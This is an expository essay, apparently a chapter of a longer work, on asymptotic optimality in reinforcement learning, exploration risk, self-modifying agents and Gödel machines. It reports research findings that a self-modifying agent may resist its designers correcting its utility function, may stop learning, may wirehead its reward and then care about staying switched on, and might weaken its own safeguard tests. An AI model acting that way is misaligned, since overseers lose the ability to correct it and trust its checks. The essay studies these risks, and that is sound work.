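An agent with unlimited time and memory can still fall short of the optimum, even if its options never change. Lattimore and Hutter study this case in their 2011 paper. Their agent stands outside its world, has the same finite set of actions at every step, and cannot alter its policy by acting. Only its knowledge grows, but since its policy chooses actions based on its history, the agent can act like a beginner after a short history and like an expert after a long one.

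The agent starts without knowing which world it is in. It could be any deterministic world in which a program computes each observation and reward from what has happened so far. Each of these worlds has an optimal policy, and Lattimore and Hutter ask whether a single policy can learn to do as well in every world as that world's optimal policy.

### Strong and weak optimality

A policy π is strongly asymptotically optimal if, for every candidate world μ,

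$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\Big[V^{*}_{\mu}(h_t)-V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_t)\Big]=0$$

Here V* is the value of the best policy from the history h at step t, and the agent's own choices produced that history. The policy is weakly asymptotically optimal if the running average of the same gap goes to zero:

$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\Big[V^{*}_{\mu}(h_t)-V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_t)\Big]=0$$

On the machine where up earns half a point and down earns nothing, let γ be 0.9. An agent that presses down only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on does so 20 times in the first million steps. Its average gap over those steps is about 0.00001, so it meets the weak standard on this machine. It fails the strong one because the gap returns to at least 0.05 each time it presses down.

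### A reward that appears after the search ends

Lattimore and Hutter prove that, for any computable discount function, no policy meets the strong standard in all the candidate worlds. The proof starts with the same two buttons. When γ is 0.9, an agent about to press down three times in a row has a value of at most 0.36, although 0.5 is available. A strongly optimal policy can therefore make only finitely many such runs.

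Suppose a second machine has the hidden reward described earlier, but the reward becomes available only at some step after that last run. From then on, the third press on down in a row gives a full point, and so does every later press on down. The policy receives the same rewards on both machines, so it acts the same way on both and never makes another run. Holding down would give two presses without reward and then a full point each time, for a value of 0.81. The agent gets at most 0.5, so it stays at least 0.31 short for ever. The second machine's rules never change, because the date when the reward becomes available is itself part of the rules.

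Building this machine requires knowing when the policy makes its last run, which is possible only if the policy is deterministic. Lattimore and Hutter state in their summary that no agent can be strongly optimal, but their proof covers only deterministic policies. Suppose instead that the agent presses down at step t with probability 1/∛t, independently of its other choices. This probability is 10 per cent at step 1,000 and 1 per cent at step 1,000,000, so the loss from exploring shrinks towards zero. The chance of three presses in a row is about 1/t, and the sum of these chances over all steps is infinite, so the agent is certain to make the run again after any given step.

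That timetable suits one particular trick, but other worlds need other exploration patterns. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) warn that an agent exploring with probability 1/t at step t may miss features that appear more and more rarely. If a button works only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, the agent has about a 29 per cent chance of never exploring at one of those steps.

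The same three researchers had already found a policy that works for all patterns, which they describe in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019). Their agent, Inq, considers "expeditions" of every length, each planned to reveal as much as possible about which world it is in. The more Inq expects to learn from an expedition, the more likely it is to take the next step, up to a probability of 1/2 for one-step expeditions and 1/36 for three-step ones. Inq never commits to finishing an expedition, because its own value would drop each time it did. Its initial beliefs leave only a finite amount to learn, so its probability of exploring goes to zero. The researchers prove that Inq's gap goes to zero with probability 1 in every computable world, including worlds with chance, provided Inq does not become more and more far-sighted.

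In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) accept a small permanent gap from optimal performance in return for a simpler method. Their agent builds no model of its world and only predicts how much reward will follow each action. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction and sometimes picks one at random. In their proof, when γ is 0.9 and the tolerated gap is 0.1, the agent picks at random once in a thousand steps, forever. They have to assume that the agent's set of possible predictors includes a correct one, although the rewards the agent predicts depend on its own later choices. They note that this self-reference connects their agent to the study of embedded agency.

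*Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2012) shows that an optimistic agent eventually acts optimally at every step if its list of candidate worlds is finite. Such an agent acts as if it were in the most rewarding world its experience still allows. In worlds without chance, each disappointment rules out at least one candidate, so a list of a thousand allows at most 999 disappointments. The hidden-reward proof, by contrast, needs an infinite list, with a candidate for every possible date.

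### How far ahead the agent looks

The weak standard is easier to meet. Lattimore and Hutter's policy lists all the candidate worlds in a fixed order and acts as if the first one that fits its history were true. At step n it also has a 1/n chance of starting a burst of random actions that lasts about log n steps. The first million steps contain about 14 bursts on average and fewer than 200 exploratory steps. With two buttons, a burst of three steps has a one in eight chance of producing any particular sequence of three presses, so an endless series of bursts is sure to produce it. For a fixed discount factor, the policy is weakly optimal with probability 1.

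No policy is even weakly optimal if the agent's foresight grows too fast. Lattimore and Hutter reach this conclusion for an agent that gives step k a weight of 1/(k(k+1)) instead of γ^k, so that at any step t, half of its concern is for what happens after step 2t. The agent always has the same two buttons, and only the distance it looks ahead grows. Pressing up gives a reward of 1/2 and pressing down gives 1/4, but pressing down without a break from some step t to step 2t makes a reward of 1 available. An agent that keeps making such runs presses down so often that its average value repeatedly falls at least 1/64 short of optimal. If it stops making them, it falls at least 1/8 short in a world where the reward of 1 becomes available later.

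Another theorem shows that if a program can carry out a deterministic policy, a world can run the same program and give a full point for any action except the one the policy picks. The policy then scores nothing, although a full point is available at every step. Lattimore and Hutter reply that such a world is about as complex as the agent, so an agent would rarely meet one unless its surroundings were hostile or contained another learner. Cohen and colleagues (2019) add that no computable policy, even a randomized one, can meet the strong standard in every computable world. The nearest substitute is a weakly optimal agent that Leike constructs. A program can produce guesses that eventually settle on the right action for this agent, but nobody can tell when they have settled.

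### When the best bet is to stop looking

Unlimited computing power is not enough for optimal behavior either. Hutter conjectured that AIXI was weakly optimal, but Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that it can stop exploring too early. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* traces this to AIXI's initial weights on its hypotheses and reports that adding exploration reduces the problem.

Cohen and colleagues (2020) give a small example in which a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. A risky action gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but the agent thinks it equally likely that the risky action will always give 0. With γ = 0.9, trying the risky action once at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, another try would have an expected value of at most 0.455, so the agent stops trying the risky action.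 If that action starts giving 1 at step 101, the agent gets 0.5 at every step forever when it could get 1.

The agent is right to stop, given its beliefs. In this example, maximising expected reward requires different actions from closing the gap in every possible world.

### Optimality in mean

Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, study a third standard, in which the expected gap goes to zero:

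$$\mathbb{E}\Big[V^{*}_{\mu}(h_t)-V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_t)\Big]\to 0$$

Leike and colleagues study an agent that picks a world at random, choosing each with the probability it currently assigns to that world. The agent follows the best policy for the chosen world for about as long as its foresight reaches, then picks again. Statisticians call this method Thompson sampling. Leike and colleagues prove that it meets the standard in any countable class of worlds, including worlds that involve chance, however fast the agent's foresight grows.

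Optimality in mean and weak optimality both allow infinitely many serious mistakes. Optimality in mean requires the chance of a serious mistake at each step to go to zero over time, while weak optimality requires the share of time taken up by such mistakes to go to zero. Neither standard implies the other. Thompson sampling fails the strong standard because it commits to a course of action. In one example, testing for a hidden reward takes two bad moves in a row, and an agent that has made the first always makes the second. With γ = 0.9, the agent falls 0.045 short of the optimal value each time, and this happens infinitely often.

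None of these standards limits how long the learning takes. An agent with γ = 0.9 initially places more than 99.99 per cent of its total weight on the first hundred steps, which a guarantee about the distant future may not cover.

### Two doors

All three standards compare the agent with the best policy from its present history. Suppose an agent must first go through one of two doors and cannot come back. The left door leads to a room with a hundred levers, one of which gives 1 point while the others give 0.8. The right door leads to a room where every lever gives 0.1. One agent goes left and settles for a lever that gives 0.8, and another goes right.

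| | Agent in the workshop | Agent in the cell |
|---|---|---|
| Value from now on | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Best value available from now on | 1 | 0.1 |
| Gap | 0.2 | 0 |
| Points after 1,000 pulls | 800 | 100 |
| Regret compared with the best choices from the start | 200 | 900 |

The agent in the cell is optimal by every asymptotic standard, yet it earns only an eighth as much as the agent in the workshop, which is optimal by none of them. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, object to the definition for this reason, noting that a robotic car cannot make up for a crash, however well it drives afterwards.

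If a one-way passage led from the workshop to the cell, the first agent could take it and cut its gap from 0.2 to zero, but it would lose 0.7 points on every later pull. It would look optimal only because losing options had lowered the best available value. The growth argument describes the opposite case, in which new options raise that value and can make an improving agent look further from optimal. A shrinking gap is therefore evidence of learning only if the best available value has not fallen.

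An agent can also knowingly ruin itself and still be optimal from its first step. With γ at 0.5, a door that gives 1 point on each of two steps and nothing afterwards has a value of 0.75, while a door that gives 0.6 points on every step forever has a value of 0.6. The optimal policy takes the first door and is 598 points behind after a thousand steps. The agent knows everything about both doors and chooses the first because it discounts later rewards so heavily.

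Leike and colleagues identify worlds where this cannot happen. They call a world recoverable if an agent that follows the worst policy until step t and then switches to the best loses less and less future value as t grows. In such worlds, under mild conditions on the discounting, an agent that is optimal in mean also has average regret that goes to zero. The two-door world is not recoverable, because taking the right door reduces future value by 0.9 however long the agent waits.

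### The danger of trying everything

In their 2020 paper, Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent that meets the strong or the weak standard in all computable worlds can't be careful enough to keep away from the cell. Suppose the agent has tried some course of action a thousand times without benefit. In one of the candidate worlds, the next try brings the highest possible reward forever. An agent that never made that try would fail to meet the standard in that world, so the agent must try again, and the same reasoning applies after every later failure.

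Cohen and colleagues conclude that, with probability 1, any event either happens or becomes inaccessible to the agent. The proof assumes that there is no way to get nearly maximal reward for ever in the true world. Suppose the event is the agent's destruction, and each dangerous experiment has a 1 per cent chance of causing it. The agent then has a 37 per cent chance of surviving a hundred experiments and about a 0.004 per cent chance of surviving a thousand. It escapes only if it becomes unable to cause its own destruction. They count this as incapacity for an advanced agent in the real world, where a person can do serious harm even with a pen, though it would be no loss for a chess program.

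The theorem depends on the agent having to succeed in every computable world, however far-fetched. One of the researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, but he never tested it. Someone who ignores that possibility is no longer guaranteed to succeed in every computable world, but he avoids a probably fatal jump. AIXI's tendency to give up on risky actions looks sensible compared with testing such possibilities.

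An agent can also leave exploration to a mentor. Cohen and colleagues design such an agent, which eventually does at least as well as its mentor and asks for help less and less often. The measure of success matters here too. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) distinguishes bringing the average chance of catastrophe per step to zero from bringing the total chance to zero. A 1 per cent risk at each of 10,000 steps is a low average, but hardly any agent would survive all the steps.

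Plaut and colleagues measure regret from a common starting point, so an agent that enters the cell while its mentor goes to the workshop incurs regret at every later step. They assume that what the agent learns in one situation carries over to similar ones. The agent's regret per step and how often it asks for help then both go to zero, even though some mistakes are permanent and it may never meet the same situation twice. The bound on regret per step can fall very slowly, though. Ignoring constant factors, it reaches 0.1 after 10,000 steps if situations differ along one dimension, but only after 10^22 steps if they differ along ten.

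### Failures that do not come from growth

All these agents have fixed options, so an embedded agent could fail in the same ways without its growth being the cause. It may stop exploring before a reward becomes available, or look so far ahead that no feasible amount of exploration is enough. Its surroundings may contain something that predicts it and works against it. It may also take an irreversible step, through ignorance or because its policy requires it to try everything. In each case, the agent either fails to close a gap or suffers a loss that the gap does not include. None of these failures supports complaint (a), because every candidate world has an optimal policy.

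To attribute a shortfall from optimal performance to growth in the number of options, one has to show that the shortfall disappears when the options stay fixed and persists when they multiply. The hard case that Ghalme and colleagues constructed for bandit arms that arrive over time comes close to meeting this condition. The average shortfall never vanishes in their case, whereas standard methods bring it to zero if all the arms are present from the start.

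## Agents that can replace their own decision rule

Lattimore and Hutter's agents can learn but cannot replace their policy. A robot replaces its policy when it edits its own program, as does a Mars rover when it runs into a rock and damages its computer. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) adds this possibility to the standard model by giving every action two parts. The first is something the agent does in the world, such as pressing a button, and the second is the name of the policy that will choose the next action.

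On the two-button machine, pressing up earns half a point and pressing down earns nothing. An agent that presses up and names its own policy keeps that policy. If it presses up and names "always down", it earns half a point now and nothing afterwards. The agent's actions come from a fixed, finite list, but the policies it can name could be all possible computer programs, of which there are infinitely many.

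### Three ways to value a modification

Everitt and colleagues also let the agent rewrite its utility function, the rule that scores what happens. To value an action, the agent then has to predict which policy will act later and decide which utility function should score the results. A realistic agent assumes that the policy it installs will do the acting, and scores everything with the utility function it has now:

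$$Q(h,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[(1-\gamma)\,u(h')+\gamma\,V^{\pi'}(h')\big]$$

Here h′ is the history after action a and the world's response, u is the current utility function, and π′ is the policy named in a. Everitt and colleagues leave out the factor 1 − γ, which is included here to keep the scale used earlier.

An ignorant agent uses its present policy instead of π′, in effect assuming that modifying itself won't change how it chooses. A hedonistic agent makes the same mistake and also scores each future moment with the utility function it will have at that moment. The table shows how the three agents value some first actions on the button machine when γ is 0.9 and the present policy is to keep pressing up. For the last row, I assume that an agent indifferent between the buttons presses down.

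| First action | Hedonistic | Ignorant | Realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press up, change nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Press up, switch to "always down" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Press up, score everything as 1 from now on | 1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the last row with an agent that plays chess by typing its moves. A bug lets it type a command that sets its utility to 1 whatever happens. The hedonistic agent types the command because no plan could have a higher value, and afterwards it may care only about staying switched on. The ignorant agent is indifferent between all modifications, so it may wreck itself by accident. Everitt and colleagues think that designers who treat the agent as separate from its world will typically build an ignorant agent. The realistic agent leaves its utility function alone because a successor that is always satisfied would have no reason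 to win at chess.

### Why an optimal policy still exists

With infinitely many names, the agent has infinitely many actions, but the usual proof that an optimal policy exists covers only finitely many. Everitt and colleagues get around this by reducing each self-modifying policy to the deeds that it and its successors would perform after each series of observations. The result is an ordinary policy with the same value as the original, provided that neither the agent's beliefs nor its utilities depend on which names it picked. Since there are only finitely many deeds to choose from, the usual proof applies, and one of these ordinary policies is optimal. A policy that performs the same deeds and names itself at every step never modifies itself, and it is optimal in the larger model too.

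They then prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts through self-modification will do as well, by the original utility function, as the first would have done. An action that installs a worse policy would have a lower value, so the agent would choose a different action. The result covers only situations the agent can reach, so a successor might still behave badly in situations that never arise.

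The agent also gains nothing by modifying itself, because the best unmodified policy is already as good as any other. This is strange in a model of self-improvement. Real programs usually need replacing because they are too slow or too simple, but in this model every policy computes its actions instantly. Everitt and colleagues mention faster computation as a benefit of self-modification, as in the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself once it has proved that the change is worthwhile. But their model assigns no value to speed, so it describes the dangers of self-modification better than the benefits.

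The paper also lists some drawbacks of realistic agents. If the designers made a mistake in the utility function, the agent will resist their attempts to correct it. An agent meant to learn its values over time may modify itself to stop learning. A realistic agent may also stop exploring. This matters for the asymptotic standards because several of the agents that meet them do so by making choices that look bad at the time. If such an agent can rewrite itself and judges the rewrite by expected utility, it may remove the exploration and lose the guarantee. The ability to self-modify could then leave a lasting gap between the agent's performance and the optimum, which a fixed agent would close.

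### More policies than names

It would be simpler to let the agent switch to any policy whatever, but that is impossible. Everitt and colleagues give a short counting argument, which Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, repeat. A policy gives an action for every history, and actions contain names. Each new name therefore creates new actions, which create new histories, and so there are more policies to name. If every policy had its own name, the number of policies |Π| would have to satisfy

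$$|\Pi|=\big(d\,|\Pi|\big)^{|\mathcal{H}|}$$

where d is the number of deeds and |𝓗| is the number of histories. There are at least as many histories as policies, since the first action alone could name any of them. With two deeds, the right-hand side is therefore at least 2 to the power |Π|, which is always larger than |Π|, even for infinite sets.

Adding names for policies creates even more policies that need names. For example, suppose an agent has two buttons, up and down, and acts for two steps in a world that always responds in the same way. With one name, the agent has two actions and must choose in three histories (at the start, after up, and after down), which gives 2³ = 8 policies. With eight names, it has 16 actions and 17 histories, which gives 16¹⁷ policies, or about 3 × 10²⁰.

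There are more policies than names, but very few of the extra policies give the agent anything new to do. In two steps, the agent can press up twice, down twice, or each button once in either order. All 3 × 10²⁰ policies lead to one of these four results, and policies with the same result differ only in the names they pick and in how they would respond to names that might have come before. The list of names also stays the same while the agent acts, so its options don't grow. Everitt and colleagues also prove that one can always add a name for an optimal policy to the list. The shortage of names therefore doesn't support complaint (a), that no best option exists.

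The added name may, however, refer to a policy that no computer can run. An agent whose names are all programs could then never install the optimal policy, although it could come close. When γ is 0.9, the steps after the 44th carry less than 1 per cent of the total weight, so a program with a table of the best responses for the first 44 steps would come within 0.01 of the optimal value. With two possible observations at each step, the table would need about 18 trillion entries, and the program might still be useless on the 45th step.

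### Small errors that grow

Tětek and colleagues focus on that last possibility. They keep the two-part actions but let the agent be slightly imperfect in how well it chooses, what it wants, what it believes, or how much it discounts the future. The table gives the most that each kind of agent can lose, measured from the step in question, with a discount factor of 0.9. A loss of 1 means losing everything.

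| Imperfection | Largest loss |
|---|---|
| Its first choice is up to 0.01 worse than the best | 0.01 at step 1, rising to 1 by step 45 |
| Its utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 | 0.02 at any step |
| Its probabilities for the next observation are wrong by up to 0.01 | 0.17 at any step |
| It discounts by 0.9 when 0.99 would be correct | 0.87 at any step |

Only the first imperfection gets worse through self-modification. An agent that optimises perfectly for slightly wrong goals would not install a successor that served those goals less well. Its error stays the same size, but it can be large. For example, the impatient agent in the last row prefers a full point on each of the first seven steps to a full point on every later step, and so gives up most of the points it could have had.

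For an agent that chooses imperfectly, the bound on the expected loss at step t is

$$\min\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\;1\right)$$

where ε is the most it can lose as judged from the first step. The reason is that losses shrink when the agent looks at them from a distance. With γ at 0.9, a successor that falls 0.0111 short tomorrow costs only 0.01 today. That successor can accept one that falls 0.0123 short, and so on, with the tolerated loss growing by a ninth at each handover.

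Tětek and colleagues show that this can happen. In their example, one button gives a full point and the other gives nothing. Each policy presses a button and names the next policy as its replacement. With ε at 0.01 and γ at 0.9, the first 44 policies can press the good button and all the rest the bad one. The loss from the first step is 0.9⁴⁴, which is just under 0.01. It rises to 0.08 from step 21, 0.23 from step 31 and 0.66 from step 41, and from step 45 onward the agent gets nothing.

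Better optimisation delays the collapse only a little. Reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 moves the point at which the agent may have lost everything from step 45 to step 89. Heavier discounting moves that point earlier, to step 8 if γ is 0.5. The decline can also be sudden. If some observation has a 1 per cent chance of appearing at the first step, the agent can plan to hand over to a useless successor whenever it appears and still stay within its limit of 0.01.

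ε limits the agent's whole loss as seen from the start, so the result is not about small errors adding up at each step. If every version came within 0.01 of the best value, as judged from the moment it took over, the loss would never exceed 0.01. Tětek and colleagues assume this accuracy after every history for agents that cannot modify themselves. Without that assumption, even an agent that cannot modify itself could follow a fixed policy of pressing the good button 44 times and then the bad one forever. Self-modification allows an agent that would have stayed accurate to hand control to one that won't.

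Whether the decline matters depends on why the agent discounts. Someone who really cares less about later rewards has lost at most 0.01, and Tětek and colleagues accept that such a person need not worry. They are concerned about designers who care about the distant future and discount only because planning without discounting is too hard. Their figures are worst cases, so some imperfect agents may do better.

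### If a modification also adds deeds

In both papers, the agent can make any modification at any time, without penalty and with no direct effect on the world. This assumption is cautious for studying safety, since an agent with less power over itself has fewer ways to go wrong, but generous for studying optimality, because the agent can install the best available policy at once. Tětek and colleagues also say that their setting is dualistic, meaning that the agent stands outside its world except for its special renaming actions. They doubt that one could define self-modification for an agent with no clear boundary.

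The proof assumes that the list of deeds is fixed, but in the growth argument it is not. If installing a new policy added buttons, as "build" does on the growing button machine, names would affect what the agent can do. The step in the proof that leaves names out would then fail, and an agent that never modified itself would fall short of the best plan.

Other parts of the theory would still hold. An optimal policy exists as long as the agent has finitely many deeds at any one time and rewards stay between 0 and 1, because there are only finitely many ways to act before discounting makes later rewards negligible. Installing a successor would still have a lower value if the successor were inferior, so a perfect realistic agent would still not harm itself.

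Rewards can even grow a little, because steady growth can be absorbed into the discount factor, as Tětek and colleagues point out. If the highest possible reward rises by 5 per cent per step and γ is 0.9, the problem is equivalent to one with fixed rewards and a discount factor of 0.945. An imperfect agent's value then falls more slowly as a share of the best available value, because later steps carry more weight, and the agent may lose everything by step 83 instead of step 45. But if rewards can double at each step, the combined factor is above 1 and there may be no optimum, as on the machine where each new button doubles the reward.

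### Learning with a growing set of ideas

An agent that adds to its own abilities must learn what the new ones are good for. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) study when an agent can still learn from examples while changing the set of rules it chooses from. They measure the size of such a set by its VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the rules can label in every possible way.

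In their example, the agent sorts points on a line into plus and minus by the sign of a polynomial. A polynomial of degree 1 can label any two points in all four ways, but it cannot label three points plus, minus, plus, so these rules have a VC dimension of 2. Each extra degree raises the VC dimension by one. With 20 examples and degree 19, the agent can fit any labels perfectly, even random ones, so a perfect fit is no evidence about the next point's label. An agent that raises the degree whenever this improves its fit may therefore approve every step and end up unable to learn.

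Wang and colleagues prove that a learning guarantee holds for every source of data if and only if all the rules the agent could ever reach, taken together, have a VC dimension of at most some finite K. With m examples, the agent's error then exceeds that of the best rule in its set by at most about √(K/m), ignoring constants and smaller terms. They also let K grow with the amount of data, though this gives a separate guarantee for each sample size. If K grows as the square root of m, the bound on excess error falls from about 0.1 with 10,000 examples to 0.01 with 100 million. If K is always a hundredth of m, the bound stays at about 0.1. As with newly arriving bandit arms, the agent can approach the best available choice if its options grow more slowly than its data.

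To stay within the limit, Wang and colleagues propose that an agent accept a change only if the new rules fit under the cap and the error on separate test data falls by a clear margin. With high probability, each accepted change then reduces the true error by at least a fixed amount. If the error starts at 0.30, the best rule under the cap has an error of 0.10, and the fixed amount is 0.01, there can be at most 20 changes. The test must be protected from the agent, which could otherwise weaken it. Wang and colleagues recognise this as a regress, in which each safeguard needs another, and do not claim to have solved it.

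The lack of a guarantee also does not prove that learning will fail. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that modern neural networks often learn far better than worst-case bounds suggest. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) nevertheless uses their theorem to raise a practical concern. Human corrections are also examples to learn from, so if an agent's set of possible rules grows without limit, a finite number of corrections may no longer determine how it behaves in other situations.

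These guarantees assume that the examples come from a fixed source that the agent does not influence. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, points out that a self-improving agent often produces its own training data, tests and tools. In his view, this removes the guarantee but does not show that learning fails. Earlier work found that repeated retraining can still converge if the agent affects the data only weakly. Sengupta leaves open whether the classical results still hold. A survey, *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), also leaves open whether results like those of Everitt and Tětek hold when systems built on language models revise their own methods of improvement many times.

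*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a more hopeful result for a narrower case. The agent can change its prompts, code and tools, but its language model stays fixed. It accepts a change only if tests show that the gain on tasks it used to fail outweighs any possible loss on the others. If it fails 40 per cent of its tasks, and its results on the remaining 60 per cent may shift by 0.05 on average, the possible loss is 0.03, so the gain must be larger than that. If the agent makes 20 changes, each with an estimated gain of at least 0.01 and at most a 0.25 per cent chance of being a mistake, the total gain is at least 0.2 with a probability of at least 95 per cent. Tětek's agent can get worse because nobody checks its successors afresh, whereas here each new version is tested before it takes over.

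The rule also cannot approve any change once the agent's average score is high enough. For an agent that fails 10 per cent of its tasks, with the same permitted shift of 0.05 and a total measurement error of 0.02, that limit is 0.935 out of 1. Better changes may still exist, and Cai and colleagues give another rule that can approve some of them by measuring each candidate's own losses. But as the score approaches 1, the remaining gains shrink and confirming them can take more testing. Cai and colleagues also construct a case in which a good first change leaves the agent with no chance of producing another acceptable one.

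All of this assumes that the agent's tasks stay the same. If they change, Cai and colleagues subtract the accumulated change from the guaranteed gain. An agent that gains 0.01 with each modification, but whose new abilities shift its mix of tasks by 0.02 each time, is not guaranteed to make progress.

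## Programs that rewrite themselves after a proof or a test

Computation takes time on a real computer, unlike in Everitt and colleagues' model, so a faster program can be worth having even if it makes the same choices. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that takes this into account. It may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. More recent programs test their rewrites instead.

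### From the first program to the first rewrite

A Gödel machine is an ordinary computer with special starting software. One part of the software, the problem solver, deals with the world and may be quite poor at it. The other part searches for proofs. It starts from axioms, which are statements that it accepts without proof. They describe:

- the hardware, including how each instruction changes the machine's memory
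- the starting software, including the proof searcher itself
- whatever the designer knows about the environment
- the costs of computing and acting, the rewards, and the utility function

The designer also adds the usual rules of logic, arithmetic and probability. A typical utility function is the expected total reward from the present until the end of the machine's life at time T:

$$u(s,Env)=\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\left[\sum_{\tau=\text{now}}^{T} r(\tau)\;\Big|\;s,Env\right]$$

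Here s is the machine's internal state, Env is the state of its environment, r(τ) is the reward at time τ, and μ is the probability distribution that governs the environment, which the machine may not know. Searching for proofs takes time that the machine could have spent earning rewards, so the utility accounts for the rewards lost during the search.

The searcher runs many small programs that write proofs. Each program can add a line only by citing an axiom, applying a rule of logic to earlier lines, or recording a fact about the machine's current memory. The search runs in rounds, each twice as long as the last, and divides the time in each round among the programs by weight, with shorter programs getting more. If a program with a weight of 1/1,024 needs 1,000 steps to write a useful proof, it gets enough time in the round of about a million steps. Counting the earlier rounds, the search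 finds the proof within about two million steps.

Along with the proof, the small program supplies the code that would carry out the rewrite, which Schmidhuber calls the "switchprog". The machine runs this code only if the proof ends in a statement of the following form, called a target theorem:

$$u\big[\text{run the switchprog at } t_1\big]\;>\;u\big[\text{keep the present software at } t_1\big]$$

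The time t₁ lies slightly in the future because checking the proof takes time. Keeping the present software includes continuing the search. Once the switchprog runs, it may replace all the software, including the proof searcher.

### What the optimality theorem guarantees

Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem applies to any formally stated utility function and assumes that the axioms are consistent, so they never prove both a statement and its opposite. Here "globally optimal" means only that if the machine runs a switchprog because it has proved the target theorem, starting that switchprog has higher utility than waiting for the proof searcher to produce another one later. The proof is short because the value of keeping the present software already includes every rewrite that the search would later find.

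Suppose the machine has 100 hours left and earns 1 point an hour. It considers a rewrite that would earn 2 points an hour but delete the proof searcher, for a total of 200. If it kept searching, it would find a program after 50 hours that earns 5 points an hour, for a total of 300. The target theorem is false here, so a machine with true axioms cannot prove it. The rule therefore stops such a machine from accepting a rewrite that would earn less than continuing to search. A rewrite that earned 2 points an hour and left the searcher running would bring 350 points, and the machine could accept that one.

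Now suppose that the better program would take 90 hours to find. Waiting would bring 140 points, so the rewrite that deletes the searcher now satisfies the target theorem, because it brings 200. This choice is globally optimal in Schmidhuber's sense, yet it earns only 40 per cent of the 500 points that the same hardware could have earned by installing the better program at once. The theorem compares a rewrite with what the present searcher would achieve, so a slower searcher sets a lower standard for the rewrite to meet.

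The guarantee also depends on the axioms being true. Consistent axioms can still be wrong about the hardware or the environment, and the machine could then prove that a harmful rewrite is useful. The guarantee depends on the utility function too, because the machine evaluates every rewrite by its current one, as Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent does.

Finally, the machine adopts only changes that it can prove are improvements. Schmidhuber accepts that in some environments it could never prove a target theorem. It would then keep its poor initial software throughout its lifetime without violating the optimality theorem, which covers only rewrites that take place. He replies that humans could not do much either if no proof exists, but people adopt many improvements without proof because they seem to work.

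If memory and lifetime are limited, only finitely many programs fit on the machine, so one of them is best. The theorem doesn't limit how far the machine's program can fall short of that one, so complaint (b), that the gap never shrinks, could still hold. Schmidhuber also allows the machine to extend its hardware. It might prove that it should spend 10 of its 100 years building a faster computer. If that raised its yearly reward from 1 unit to 3, it would receive 270 units in total instead of 100, even if it received nothing while building. The theorem still holds when the machine's options grow in this way, but the axioms must describe the new options well enough for a proof.

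*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) claims that the guarantee also applies to a self-improvement scheme for language models, once someone supplies the axioms and the utility function. The guarantee would have the same limits there.

### Why a program cannot fully trust its own proofs

Gödel showed that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency. Löb's theorem, which explains why Emmy took the five-dollar note, implies that such a system can prove "if I can prove X, then X is true" only for sentences X that it can already prove.

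This causes a problem when an agent hands over to a successor that accepts the same axioms and will act only after proving that its action is safe. The first agent would like to infer that the action will be safe because the successor will have proved it. That inference assumes that whatever these axioms prove is true, which the agent cannot prove. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls this the Löbian obstacle. An agent could still trust a successor with suitably weaker axioms, but then each generation could prove less than the one before.

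Schmidhuber argues that a proof about one rewrite also covers all the later rewrites that follow from it, so the regress of improving the improver reduces to a single level. The obstacle makes such proofs harder to find than he suggests. For example, he expects that it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher is beneficial. But finding later rewrites sooner helps only if those rewrites are good, and the machine seems to need the missing principle to prove that in general. His theorem still holds, because it does not guarantee that the machine will be able to justify any particular number of rewrites.

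*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong did not show that such agents would preserve their own properties in their successors. The paper sketches basic results of this kind for agents that maximise expected utility. An agent may still have good reason to trust a successor that is far from the best it could have built.

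### When the world does not wait

In Hutter's model, the world does not change while the agent computes. In *Gödel Agents in a Scalable Synchronous Agent Framework*, by Zimmermann, Henze and Cremers, the world keeps reacting to the agent's latest output while the agent works on a hard problem. This lets them distinguish adaptation, which means finding a better action, from self-improvement, which means finding the same action sooner.

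Their "Gödel agent" does not have to search for proofs, because they define it only by its results. They take a set of agents and a set of environments, and write S(A, E) for the score of agent A in environment E. An agent's loss in an environment is the best score that any agent in the set achieves there minus its own. The Gödel agent is the one whose largest loss is smallest:

$$\arg\min_{A}\;\max_{E}\;\Big[\max_{A'}S(A',E)-S(A,E)\Big]$$

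Suppose one specialist scores 10 in the first environment and 0 in the second, another specialist scores the reverse, and a generalist scores 7 and 6. Measured against the best score in each environment, each specialist's largest loss is 10. The generalist's largest loss is 4, the smallest of the three, so it is the Gödel agent.

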